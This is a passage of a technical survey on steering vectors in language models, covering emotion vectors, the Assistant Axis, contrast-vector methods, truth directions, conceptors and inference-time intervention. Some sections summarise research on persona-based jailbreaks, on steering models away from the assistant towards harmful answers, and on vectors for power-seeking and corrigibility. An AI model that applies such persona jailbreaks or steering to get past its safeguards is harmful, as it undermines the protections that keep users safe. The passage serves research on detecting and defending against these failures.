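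Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising. They expect that an ordinary embedding model, applied to the same stories or even to the emotion words, might show a similar structure. The model also wrote the stories, so the vectors reflect how it writes about emotions. The positive–negative dimension is the most robust, as in the studies by Kozlowski and Boutyline. Arousal is less stable, since it falls on a mixture of the second and third components that varies by layer.

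Emotions of opposite valence, such as joy and sadness, have vectors with negative cosine similarity. This is partly because the third step of the procedure subtracts the average across emotions. Suppose the average hidden state is (1, 3) for joyful stories and (−1, 3) for sad ones, where the second coordinate represents what emotional stories share. Their cosine similarity is 0.8. Subtracting the average, (0, 3), leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which point in opposite directions. The two emotions are therefore opposites relative to the average emotion, although their original vectors may be quite similar.

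A single emotion vector has one named end, and its other end depends on the emotions in the collection. Converting a vector to word scores with the unembedding matrix shows which words it makes more or less probable. The "happy" vector raises "excited" and lowers "silence", "anger" and "angry". The "proud" vector lowers "worse", "urgent" and "desperate". None of the lowered words looks like a dictionary antonym of the vector's name. The words that the "sad" vector lowers, "excited" and "excitement", come closer.

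Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe the 171 vectors as unipolar and argue that concepts such as sentiment require examples from both poles. In two Gemma models, the ten main directions in a mixture of positive and negative texts captured at least 95% of the squared length of the difference between the positive and negative averages. The ten main directions in either kind of text alone captured only about 10%, so little can be learned about the direction from positive to negative texts from differences among positive texts.

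The emotion vectors also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between activities in pairs drawn from a set of 64, which ranged from helping with trusted tasks to defrauding elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" vector, the higher its score tended to be (r = 0.71), and the reverse held for "hostile" (r = −0.74). In a second experiment, they steered with the vectors at the words describing half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303.

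Across 35 emotions, correlation with preference in the first experiment predicted the steering effect in the second (r = 0.85). Much of this relationship could come from the positive–negative component that the emot
vectors share. To find out whether "blissful" has any effect that "joyful" or "optimistic" does not, one would have to steer with the part of its vector outside that component.

### The Assistant Axis

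The ends of a component can be harder to name when the examples are whole characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied 275 roles, from "gamer" to "oracle", in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five instructions for each role and asked the models the same 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the hidden states separately over each role's full and partial responses, producing 377 to 463 vectors per model.

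PCA needed 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to account for 70% of the variance among these vectors. These components describe differences between roles, and they accounted for only 19% to 34% of the total variance in hidden states on 18,777 responses to ordinary chat messages.

The table shows two of the five most extreme roles at each end of the first three components.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
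|---|---|---|---|
| First | bohemian, trickster – engineer, analyst | bohemian, wanderer – evaluator, examiner | ghost, hermit – interpreter, tutor |
| Second | chef, bartender – synthesizer, theorist | swarm, hive – procrastinator, amateur | swarm, hive – teenager, amateur |
| Third | archaeologist, collector – teacher, tutor | caregiver, counselor – hacker, spy | idealist, survivor – robot, mathematician |

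The first component ranks the roles almost identically in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The second runs roughly from collective to individual in Qwen and Llama (correlation 0.89), but from informal to systematic in Gemma. The third differs in all three models, and Lu and colleagues put question marks after their labels, such as "empathetic–blunt" for Qwen. They chose the labels by inspecting the roles and did not test these later components by steering.

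The researchers also recorded responses to the same questions with no role assigned, to see where the default assistant falls among the roles. On the first component, these responses were only 3% of the range from the end with the evaluators and tutors. On the next nine components, they were 27% to 50% of the range from the nearer end. The first component therefore seems to measure how closely a role resembles the default assistant.

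The team then built a contrast vector for this difference, called the Assistant Axis, by subtracting the average of all fully played roles from the average default response. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first principal component was above 0.71 in every model. They recommend the contrast vector for other models because the first principal component may not have the same meaning there.

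The assistant end is easy to name, but the other end is an average of roles as different as ghosts, pirates and teenagers. The steering results reflect this mix. The team told the models to play roles close to the assistant, such as a lawyer or an economist, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" Without steering, the models usually identified themselves as AI systems. When the team steered them away from the assistant end, they increasingly took on other identities, which differed by model. Qwen tended to invent a human life, such as that of an economist born in São Paulo. Gemma mostly produced nonhuman characters, while Llama split evenly between human and nonhuman ones. At the strongest settings, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

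PCA measures variation around an average, so a component always has two ends, but this doesn't guarantee that both ends contain a recognisable group. "Role-playing" describes what the characters at the end opposite the assistant have in common, which is mainly that they are not the assistant.

A vague far end did not make the axis useless for control. The team tested 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers, that told the model to adopt a persona willing to comply. They succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, and steering towards the assistant significantly reduced this rate. A gentler method, called activation capping, changes a hidden state only if its projection on the axis falls below a threshold τ:

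h' = h − min(h · v − τ, 0) v

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1. If the threshold is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v to bring the projection up to 5. If the projection is 6, nothing changes. Capping at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on four tests of ability.

Distance from the assistant is a crude measure of harm. In tests on Qwen, the team asked the model to play a role and then asked it a harmful question. The lower the projection after the role prompt, the more often the next answer was harmful, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52 in size). "Angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but "demon" led to a higher rate of harmful answers, so telling these roles apart takes at least one more axis.

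### The axis in 31 languages

Lu and colleagues worked only in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeated the procedure on Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. GPT-5.6 Sol translated the prompts, and no native speakers checked the translations. The cosine similarity between the English axis and those of the other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, and averaged 0.743.

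Random variation between responses cannot explain the low values. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If English and Swahili had the same underlying axis, noise of this size would lower the measured cosine only to about 0.93.

Languages with more text on the web had axes more similar to the English axis. The average cosine similarity to English was 0.846 for high-resource languages, 0.777 for medium-resource ones and 0.577 for low-resource ones. Fewer responses in low-resource languages fully played the assigned role, but the trend was the same when Yoo and colleagues included all responses. Tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) also break low-resource languages into more pieces. This accounted for part of the difference in direction, but the amount of web text still predicted similarity after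 the researchers controlled for tokenization. Gemma 2 27B showed a similar trend, and Llama 3.3 70B a weaker one.

These differences affect how an English axis works in other languages. Without role-play, the average projection was above the English capping threshold only in English, so the cap would alter ordinary responses in the other 30 languages. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis also produced slightly more harmful answers than steering along the English axis.

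Chinese was an exception to the trend. It has plenty of web text, but its axis had a cosine of only 0.621 with English and an average of 0.509 with the other languages. It was also the longest of the 31 axes, so the default assistant and the played roles were further apart than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant might include some rule-following, since Qwen models avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese. They could not test this without the training data.

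They also estimated which words each axis makes the model more likely to produce. In most languages, the assistant end raised the probability of words such as "recommendations", "assistance" and "support", and the other end raised that of Chinese literary words such as those for "eternal" and "forever". For the Chinese axis, the words at the assistant end included "adherence" and some unrelated sexual terms, and those at the other end included casual English words such as "really", "pretty" and "everybody". Changing only the language of the prompts can therefore produce an axis with different ends.

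## Contrast vectors from pairs of prompts

No pair of antonyms captures behaviours such as seeking power, agreeing with whatever a user claims or answering in German. To find a direction for such a behaviour, researchers usually run a model on texts that show it and texts that do not, then subtract one set's average hidden state from the other's. The meaning of the resulting contrast vector depends on everything that differs between the two sets.

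### From one pair to many

Turner and colleagues introduced the simplest version, Activation Addition, in 2023. To make the model GPT-2 XL more loving, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt "Love" and record the hidden states just before layer 6.
2. Do the same for "Hate" and subtract the results, position by position.
3. Run the model on a new text, such as "I hate you because".
4. Just before layer 6, add five times the difference to the hidden states at the start of this text and let the model continue.

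The model called the person a coward without steering and wonderful with it. Adding "Love" and subtracting "Hate" preserved the model's abilities better than adding "Love" alone, and even subtracting the hidden states for a blank space helped. The method did not always work. For example, Turner and colleagues spent an hour looking for a vector that would make the model speak French and did not find one.

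As with antonyms, a single pair is a noisy guide, so Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues developed, averages over many pairs:

v = (1/n) × the sum of [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)] over n pairs

Here h is the hidden state at the last token. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), x⁺ and x⁻ are usually the same multiple-choice question followed by different answers. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for power-seeking. The question asks whether having more power would help the model achieve its objectives. Answer (A) is that it would, and answer (B) is that power corrupts. One text ends in "(A)" and the other in "(B)". The letters also differ, but this difference cancels out if (A) is the power-seeking answer in half of the questions.

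Hao and colleagues varied the number of pairs in Llama 3 8B and 70B and found little improvement beyond 80 to 100. Vectors from very few pairs damaged general ability the most. A vector from one pair lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 31% in the 8B model and 60% in the 70B model. With 55 pairs, the 70B model's score fell by 7%, and with 89 pairs, the 8B model scored slightly higher than without steering. Even with more pairs, the vectors had no obvious effect on questions in a new format.

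A plain average also gives more weight to pairs whose hidden states are far apart. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that vectors from such pairs had stronger effects, and that much of this advantage disappeared once all the vectors had the same length. Kozlowski and colleagues avoided the unequal weighting in their antonym axes by scaling each difference to length 1 before averaging.

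### Principal components and their sign

Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from similar pairs but takes the first principal component of the differences instead of their average. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) adds a reversed copy of each difference before applying PCA. This helps because PCA finds only directions along which the data vary. If every pair differed by the same vector, the differences would not vary at all, but adding the reversed copies makes the set vary along that vector.

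The reversed copies also make the component's sign arbitrary, so PCA might return a direction that points toward honesty or toward deception. To set the sign, one projects labelled examples onto the direction and reverses it if the negative examples score higher than the positive ones.

A second problem is that the largest variation may be unrelated to the concept. Suppose the first coordinate represents honesty and the second represents answer length. If the honest answer is longer in one pair and shorter in another, the differences might be (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which is the honesty direction. But the squared entries add up to 2 for honesty and 18 for length, so the first principal component is (0, 1), the length direction. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) shows on real datasets that the direction of highest variance can miss the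 shift from negative to positive examples.

*Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization* nevertheless prefers PCA, because PCA's "empathetic" and "formal" directions overlapped less than those from differences of means (average cosine similarity of 0.41 versus 0.53). This is weak evidence, since noisier directions would also overlap less.

### Subtraction keeps every systematic difference

Suppose the coordinates stand for honesty, answer length and language. The honest answers in a contrast set average (1, 3, 5) and the deceptive ones average (−1, 1, 5). Their difference is

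(1, 3, 5) − (−1, 1, 5) = (2, 2, 0)

Language cancels out because all the answers are in English, but length remains in the vector because the honest answers are longer. As a result, the vector's cosine similarity with honesty is only 0.71. Adding a thousand more pairs of this kind would not help, because their honest answers would be longer too. If the researcher lengthens the deceptive answers to match the honest ones, the deceptive average becomes (−1, 3, 5) and the difference between the two averages is (2, 0, 0).

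Even with the same positive examples, the choice of negative examples can change which concept the vector represents. Suppose the two coordinates are now warmth and emotional intensity, with love letters at (2, 3), hate letters at (−2, 3) and tax forms at (0, 0). Love letters minus hate letters gives (4, 0), which is warmth. Love letters minus tax forms gives (2, 3), which is mostly emotional intensity.

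Researchers try to make the two texts in a pair as similar as possible. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses sentences that differ in one word, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 subjects for each concept. For longer texts, *VSPO* (2026) takes a response from the model and has a stronger model rewrite it twice, once towards each end of a property.

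Some confounds come from the model's mistakes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studied a task with labels such as "entailment" (one sentence follows from another) and "contradiction". If a model mostly fails on one label, the average representation of its successes minus that of its failures points towards the other label. Steering with this vector makes the model choose that label more often without improving its reasoning. Taking the first principal component did not remove the confound, and steering with it lowered accuracy on entailment cases to 44.2%. One proposed remedy is to balance successes and failures within each label, so that the labels cancel out.

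### Truth and negation

To find a direction for truth, one can write hundreds of short statements in the same form, half of them true. If every statement is affirmative, such as "The city of Paris is in France", the true statements are also the ones that pair a city with its own country, so a direction learned from them can fail on statements with "not".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions. They used statements on six topics, with a negated version of each, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. In LLaMA3-8B, they used layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. They approximated each hidden state as

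h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same when the statements are affirmative, but it points the opposite way when they contain "not".

| Statement | τ | p | τp |
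|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The last column is +1 whenever the statement would be true without "not", so t_P tracks whether the city and the country match in this example.

The formula also predicts when a direction from affirmative statements will fail. For those statements, the true average minus the false average is 2(t_G + t_P). For negated statements, it is 2(t_G − t_P). Along the direction t_G + t_P, the gap between true and false negated statements is

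2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_G is longer than t_P, the direction still ranks true negated statements above false ones. If the two vectors are equally long, it does not separate true from false, and if t_P is longer, it ranks the false statements higher. Including equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem, because t_P cancels out of the average.

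Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares. A random true statement scored higher along t_G than a random false one 98% of the time, whether or not the statements contained "not". t_G also separated true from false statements when they were in German or joined by "and" or "or". Their classifier, which uses t_G and polarity, was 94% accurate both on factual statements and on lies that models told in realistic scenarios. They found a similar two-dimensional pattern in Gemma, Mistral and other LLaMA models.

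Later work found that the pattern depends on the model and the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same six topics. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, a probe can do better than chance and still make many errors, and they tested each model at only one layer.

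*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) tested truth probes at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on other affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. But the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly every false negated statement above every true one. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers.

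The lengths of the two directions account for the change. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in the middle layers t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional pattern as a stage in the model's computation, which Bürger and colleagues happened to observe at layer 12. This transition could also partly explain the differences Bao and colleagues found between models, if the layers they chose fall at different stages of it.

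Truth directions can still fail in other ways after negated statements are added. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that these directions carried over to short conversations that ended in a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions for arithmetic appeared in later layers than those for simple facts, and that asking the model to judge correctness changed the directions.

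### Concepts that lack an opposite

Fantasy fiction has no opposite. One could subtract the average hidden state of sports stories from that of fantasy stories, but the result would depend on the choice of sports. Using the fantasy average by itself does not work well either, because hidden states share a large component whatever the text is about. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write the hidden state for an example as

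x = αf + b + noise

where f is the concept's direction, α is its strength in that example and b is the shared component. Averaging many examples removes most of the noise but leaves b. Mean-centring estimates b from the average hidden state on general text and subtracts it.

Converting GPT-2 XL's vectors to word scores shows the effect of centring. Without it, the fantasy, science fiction and sports vectors all had the same five top words, including "enormous" and "massive". After centring, the top words included "enchanted" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports. Mean-centring also improved simple task vectors like those that Todd and colleagues used for comparison. In GPT-J, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 29.2% to 45.7% at layer 15. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating into French, and the gain on antonyms was small. Centring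 did not help at every layer.

Mean-centring still compares two sets of texts, so the resulting vector also includes their other differences. If the general text is mostly news and web pages, the fantasy vector will include whatever distinguishes stories in general from those texts. Subtracting the average over several genres of story instead would remove this difference. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly subtracted the average over all emotions.

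Sometimes there is no separate set of negative examples. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut of subtracting the average of the entire dataset, including the positive examples, from the average of the positive examples. If a share q of the dataset is positive, the result is (1 − q) times the difference between the positive and negative averages, so it points in the same direction but is shorter. For example, it is 20% shorter if one fifth of the examples are positive.

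Even if a concept has an opposite, its absence can be the better second pole, since a comment that is not toxic need not be loving. Jorgensen and colleagues had GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments and steered it with different vectors. The mean-centred vector from loving texts produced the least toxic and most positive continuations, ahead of "Love" minus "Hate". The vector from non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity but didn't make the text much more positive, so it is the better choice for someone who only wants to remove insults.

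Subtracting one opposite from the other can also remove what they share. With the letters above, love minus hate contains warmth but no emotional intensity. To make a text more emotional, whether loving or hateful, one would average the love and hate letters and subtract the tax forms, which gives (0, 3). Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found a similar trade-off with sentiment in Gemma 2 2B. The vector from positive to negative text had a win ratio of 0.72 on negative prompts but only 0.21 on positive ones. Their conceptor, the matrix version that covers both poles, had a win ratio of 0.48 on negative prompts and 0.76 on positive ones.

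### AutoLexSteer

Writing good contrasts by hand takes time, and for a single word it is not obvious what to write. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, automate this with lists of clues, as in a guessing game. Suppose the aim is to turn "treasury" into "bank". Both prompts ask the model to guess a word and give "money" and "finance" as clues. The positive prompt adds "teller" and "account", which point to a bank, while the negative prompt adds "bonds" and "reserve", which point to a treasury. The shared clues should cancel out, leaving what distinguishes the two words. The procedure has five steps:

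1. Choose a target word with one dominant meaning. The team used 15 nouns, from "bank" to "ambiguity".
2. Collect related words from WordNet and have GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on three questions: whether it belongs to the same area of meaning as the target, whether it is distinct from the target, and whether a player could confuse the two.
3. Have GPT-4o write 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, with two or three shared clues and four or five specific to each word.
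4. Discard lists that contain the answer or a near-synonym, differ too much in length, fail a second GPT-4o check or nearly duplicate others. Also discard those that a linear probe on the steered model's hidden states cannot tell apart. About 130 pairs remain.
5. Average the differences between hidden states at the last token.

The second step is to find a source word that is neither too close in meaning to the target nor too far from it. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of word pairs with WordNet path similarity, 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of links between two meanings. They report that the ratings peaked at a similarity of about 0.4 and were low below 0.2 and above 0.7. This fits the idea that subtracting near-synonyms leaves almost nothing, while subtracting unrelated words adds a change of topic. But GPT-4o's ratings don't show which pairs steer best. The reported similarities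 are also doubtful. Since d is a whole number, the formula can only give 1, 0.5, 0.33 and so on, but the paper lists 0.86 for "belief" and "trust".

To test the vectors, the team gave Llama-3.1-8B sentence beginnings that led to the target word, the source word or an unrelated word. GPT-4o scored the shift towards the target from 0 to 2. For comparison, the team subtracted the source word's token embedding from the target's, scaled the difference to the same length as the vector being tested and added it at the same layer.

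| | Clue lists | Embedding difference |
|---|---|---|
| Score, sentences leading to the target | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| Score, sentences leading to the source | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Score, unrelated sentences | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Rise in perplexity, unrelated sentences | 0.08 | 1.42 |

The second row is a better test of steering, because the sentences in the first row already led to the target word in at least 60% of unsteered samples. A score of 0.66 is three times that of the embedding difference, but still well short of reliable replacement. For "The government moved public reserves to the", the clue-list vector changed "treasury" to "bank". The embedding difference also produced "bank", but in the sense of a riverbank. This fits the earlier point that a token embedding mixes a word's senses.

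Embedding differences may still be useful for steering in other settings. Wang and colleagues added them at layer 11, where the model may encode words differently than in the embedding layer, whereas Kozlowski and colleagues changed a model's answers by moving words within the embedding layer. The comparison also relied on GPT-4o to write the clues and test sentences and assign the scores, although its judgements of success agreed with those of human annotators on 87% of 200 items.

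The experiment with several source words measures how much the negative set matters. For "bank", "clinic" and "guilt", vectors with the same target but different sources had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 to 0.4. This cosine would be 0.5 if the target and the sources were equally long vectors at right angles to each other. Averaging the vectors from five sources raised the score on sentences leading to those sources to 0.79. The score was 0.59 for related words that the team had left out.

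Wang and colleagues then tried the method on behaviours, using source words they chose by hand. For honesty, these were "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep". On prompts where users made false claims, the average score for honest answers rose from 0.39 without steering to 1.24 with CAA and 1.54 with clue lists. On prompts where agreement was appropriate, CAA scored 0.62 and clue lists scored 0.30, meaning CAA led to more needless disagreement. Wang and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

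### Vectors from optimised inputs

A contrast vector is computed from texts and used to change hidden states. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) tested whether one can work in reverse, finding a text that has the same effect as a given vector, and then recover a vector from that text.

Akar first built a vector for answering in German from pairs of German and English questions with answers. In Gemma 2 2B, adding it at four layers made the model answer 90% of 30 English test prompts in German. The next step was to find a suffix of 20 tokens that would have the same effect when appended to a prompt:

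1. Add the vector at the fixed tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply, and record the resulting hidden states.
2. Remove the vector and append a meaningless suffix ("x x x …") to the prompt.
3. Use gradients to find promising replacements for individual tokens, and keep the candidate whose hidden states come closest to the recorded ones.
4. Repeat this 250 times.

When each prompt had its own suffix, Gemma answered 87% of the prompts in German, and three other small models did so for 97% to 100%. So for this behaviour, the steering vector produces little that ordinary input could not.

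Akar recovered a vector for each prompt by subtracting the hidden states without the suffix from those with it. Adding each prompt's own vector at twice its original strength produced German 63% of the time, while adding the average over all 30 prompts produced it 80% of the time. A likely reason is that averaging reduces the accidental features of each suffix, as in CAA.

A prompt with its suffix and the same prompt without it form an unusually well-matched contrast pair, but the positive version is always 20 tokens longer and contains odd text. Adding a random 20-token suffix to the negative version would cancel some of these differences. The method also needs an existing steering vector, so it cannot replace a contrast set for a new concept.

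Akar checked the original contrast set for a similar confound. Because both the questions and the answers were in German, the vector might have encoded the language of the question as well as that of the answer. Akar rebuilt the set with English questions throughout, so that only the answers differed, and found no measurable difference. At half the usual strength, the success rate of the suffixes stayed at 53% in Gemma and rose from 80% to 83% in Qwen3-1.7B, which is one prompt out of 30.

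## Whether reversing a vector reverses the behaviour

Subtracting a steering vector does not always reverse the behaviour that adding it produces. Subtraction lowers the activation's projection onto the vector by exactly as much as addition raises it, but the behaviour may not change symmetrically. For example, subtracting a vector that runs from cruel to kind should make a model crueller, but it may only make the model less kind or remove the kindness altogether. With some vectors, subtraction also produces more of the concept.

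### Less, none or the opposite

Suppose texts with a concept have a projection of about 3 on its unit vector v, and texts without it have a projection of about 0. If a hidden state starts at 3, adding −1 times v lowers its projection to 2 (less of the concept), adding −3 times v lowers it to 0 (none of it), and adding −5 times v lowers it to −2. The effect of reaching −2 depends on which texts, if any, have such projections. Cruel remarks have them on a kind–cruel axis, but there may be no such texts on an axis for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, because texts that don't mention the bridge are already at about 0. In that case, the later layers receive a state that was rare in training, and there's no reason to expect the opposite behaviour.

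The same coefficient can also have different outcomes at different tokens. A coefficient of −2 takes a state at 3 to 1 but a state at 1 to −1. To reach the same value everywhere, one can remove the projection instead of subtracting a fixed amount:

h' = h − (h · v)v

Removing a hidden state's projection onto the vector removes the concept only if a projection of 0 means that the concept is absent. All hidden states share a component, so texts without the concept might have a projection of 10 and texts with it a projection of 13. Removing the projection would then lower it from 13 to 0, when it only needed to fall to 10.

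*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives an example in which subtracting a vector reduced a behaviour. Subtracting a learned feature for checking an answer from several perspectives lowered the average number of such checks from 13 to 9 per response when the reasoning model R1-Llama-8B solved competition mathematics problems.

### Symmetric pushes with lopsided effects

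A vector that shifts log-odds equally in both directions can look asymmetric when its effect is measured in probabilities. Suppose a model gives the kind answer with probability 0.90, so its log-odds are ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20. If adding the vector raises the log-odds by 1, they become 3.20, a probability of 0.96. If subtracting it lowers them by 1, they become 1.20, a probability of 0.77. The probability rises by 6 percentage points but falls by 13, so the vector seems to suppress kindness about twice as well as it promotes it. From a baseline of 0.50, the two changes would be equal in size.

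Later layers can also cause a real asymmetry. If a layer replaces negative values with zero, adding 2 to a value of 1 gives 3, but subtracting 2 gives 0 instead of −1. Measuring the change in log-odds, as Kozlowski and Boutyline did for spillover, removes the first kind of asymmetry but not this one.

### Moving towards one pole or strengthening both

Reversal works well for sentiment. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with the vector from negative to positive text and with its reverse. They measured the win ratio, the share of prompts on which the steered text scores higher than the unsteered text on the target sentiment. The target sentiment is positive for positive prompts and negative for negative prompts.

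| | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vector towards positive | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Vector towards negative | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Excluding ties, the positive vector made the text more positive on 64% of positive prompts and 84% of negative ones. The reversed vector made the text more negative on 79% of positive prompts and 72% of negative ones. Each vector worked better on prompts with the opposite sentiment, which would be expected if texts already near one extreme have little room to move further towards it.

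The conceptor in the last row has a different aim. It is a matrix that keeps the directions along which a set of hidden states is large and shrinks the others. If R is the average of hhᵀ over the set, the conceptor is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

where the aperture a controls how much it keeps. It multiplies a principal direction with mean squared projection s by s/(s + a⁻²), which always lies between 0 and 1. The steered state is βCh, or a mixture of βCh and the original h, where β sets the strength.

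Suppose the first coordinate is sentiment, with a mean square of 9, and the second is unrelated, with a mean square of 0.1. With a = 1, the conceptor multiplies the first by 0.9 and the second by 0.09, so (1, 1) becomes (0.9, 0.09) and (−1, 1) becomes (−0.9, 0.09). Sentiment now dominates both states, but its sign hasn't changed in either. A conceptor therefore strengthens the topic while leaving the text at the same pole, whereas a difference vector pushes every text towards one pole.

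Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues computed the conceptor from positive and negative texts together to cover both poles. In the Gemma models, the main directions of this mixture contain nearly all of the difference vector for sentiment, while the main directions of either pole alone do not. They infer that a conceptor can achieve any effect that adding the vector can. This does not follow, because a conceptor whose main directions contain the vector does not necessarily push a state along it. In the example, the conceptor turns a neutral state of (0, 1) into (0, 0.09), which is still neutral, while adding a vector could make it positive or negative.

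The conceptor's win ratio of 0.48 on negative prompts is also no better than chance, so its effect in this test was mainly on positive prompts. On a larger set of 500 prompts, its win ratios for sentiment were 0.68 in the 2B model and 0.72 in the 9B model, while the best vector methods reached 0.56 and 0.61. One of these methods added the average hidden state of both poles, and the other did the same after subtracting the average of neutral sentences. Neither used the usual difference between poles. The comparison shows that conceptors are better than those vectors at strengthening a topic, but it does not show which method is better at moving a text towards one pole.

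A test on political leaning shows more directly that the conceptor strengthens both poles. After the instruction "You are a republican", the model chose between a left-leaning answer, a right-leaning one and two neutral ones. The conceptor raised the share of left-leaning choices from 50.3% to 54.0% and of right-leaning choices from 44.0% to 46.0%, and the neutral choices disappeared.

For a conceptor C, the counterpart of a negative coefficient is the matrix I − C, which shrinks the directions that C preserves and keeps those that C shrinks. It is meant to remove the behaviour entirely. To test this, the team combined a conceptor for views on abortion with the negation of one for views on LGBTQ rights. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the answer expressing only a view on abortion rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and the probability of the answer expressing only a view on LGBTQ rights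 fell from 0.31 to 0.22.

Conceptors made outputs grow to more than twice their normal length, usually through repetition, less often than vectors did when the researchers mixed the conceptor's output with the original state. This happened in 13% of settings with mixing and 38% when the conceptor's output replaced the state. For vectors, the rate was 30% with the neutral average subtracted and 58% with the plain average.

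### Inference-time intervention

The sentiment vectors acted on whole hidden states. Researchers can also steer the outputs of individual attention heads, and they then need a sign for each head. Inference-time intervention (ITI) takes this sign from detection. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, developed the method to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions:

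1. Join the questions with true and false answers, which gives 5,918 pairs, and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Fit a linear probe to each head's outputs and rank the heads by the probe's accuracy on held-out pairs. The best probe reached 83.3%, while many were close to the 50% of random guessing.
3. Keep the top heads. Li and colleagues kept 48.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction θ from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones.
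5. At every step of generation, replace the head's output x with

x' = x + ασθ

Here θ has length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and α sets the strength. The best α was 15, so the method moves each chosen output by 15 standard deviations. The added vectors are constant, so one can store their effect in the model's weights.

The main measure combined truthfulness with informativeness, since a model that always replies "I have no comment" would be perfectly truthful. In a comparison of directions, the score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probes' directions and 42.3% with the differences of averages. The probes' directions were again better for reading but worse for steering. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger steering eventually lowered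 the combined score because the model declined to answer more often.

ITI assumes that if true answers lie further along a head's direction than false ones, adding that direction should lead to true answers. Li and colleagues tested the selected heads together, so the combined result could have masked heads that pushed towards false answers.

### Directions that detect a concept but suppress it

*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) tested this assumption one attention head at a time in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. It covered five concepts: wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring short-term rewards), refusal, truthfulness and corrigibility (here, willingness to accept becoming less helpful, harmless and honest). For each head, the vector v was the head's average output on texts with the concept minus its average output on texts without it.

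They measured discriminability by AUC, the score that An and colleagues used for antonym axes:

AUC = P(r⁺ · v > r⁻ · v)

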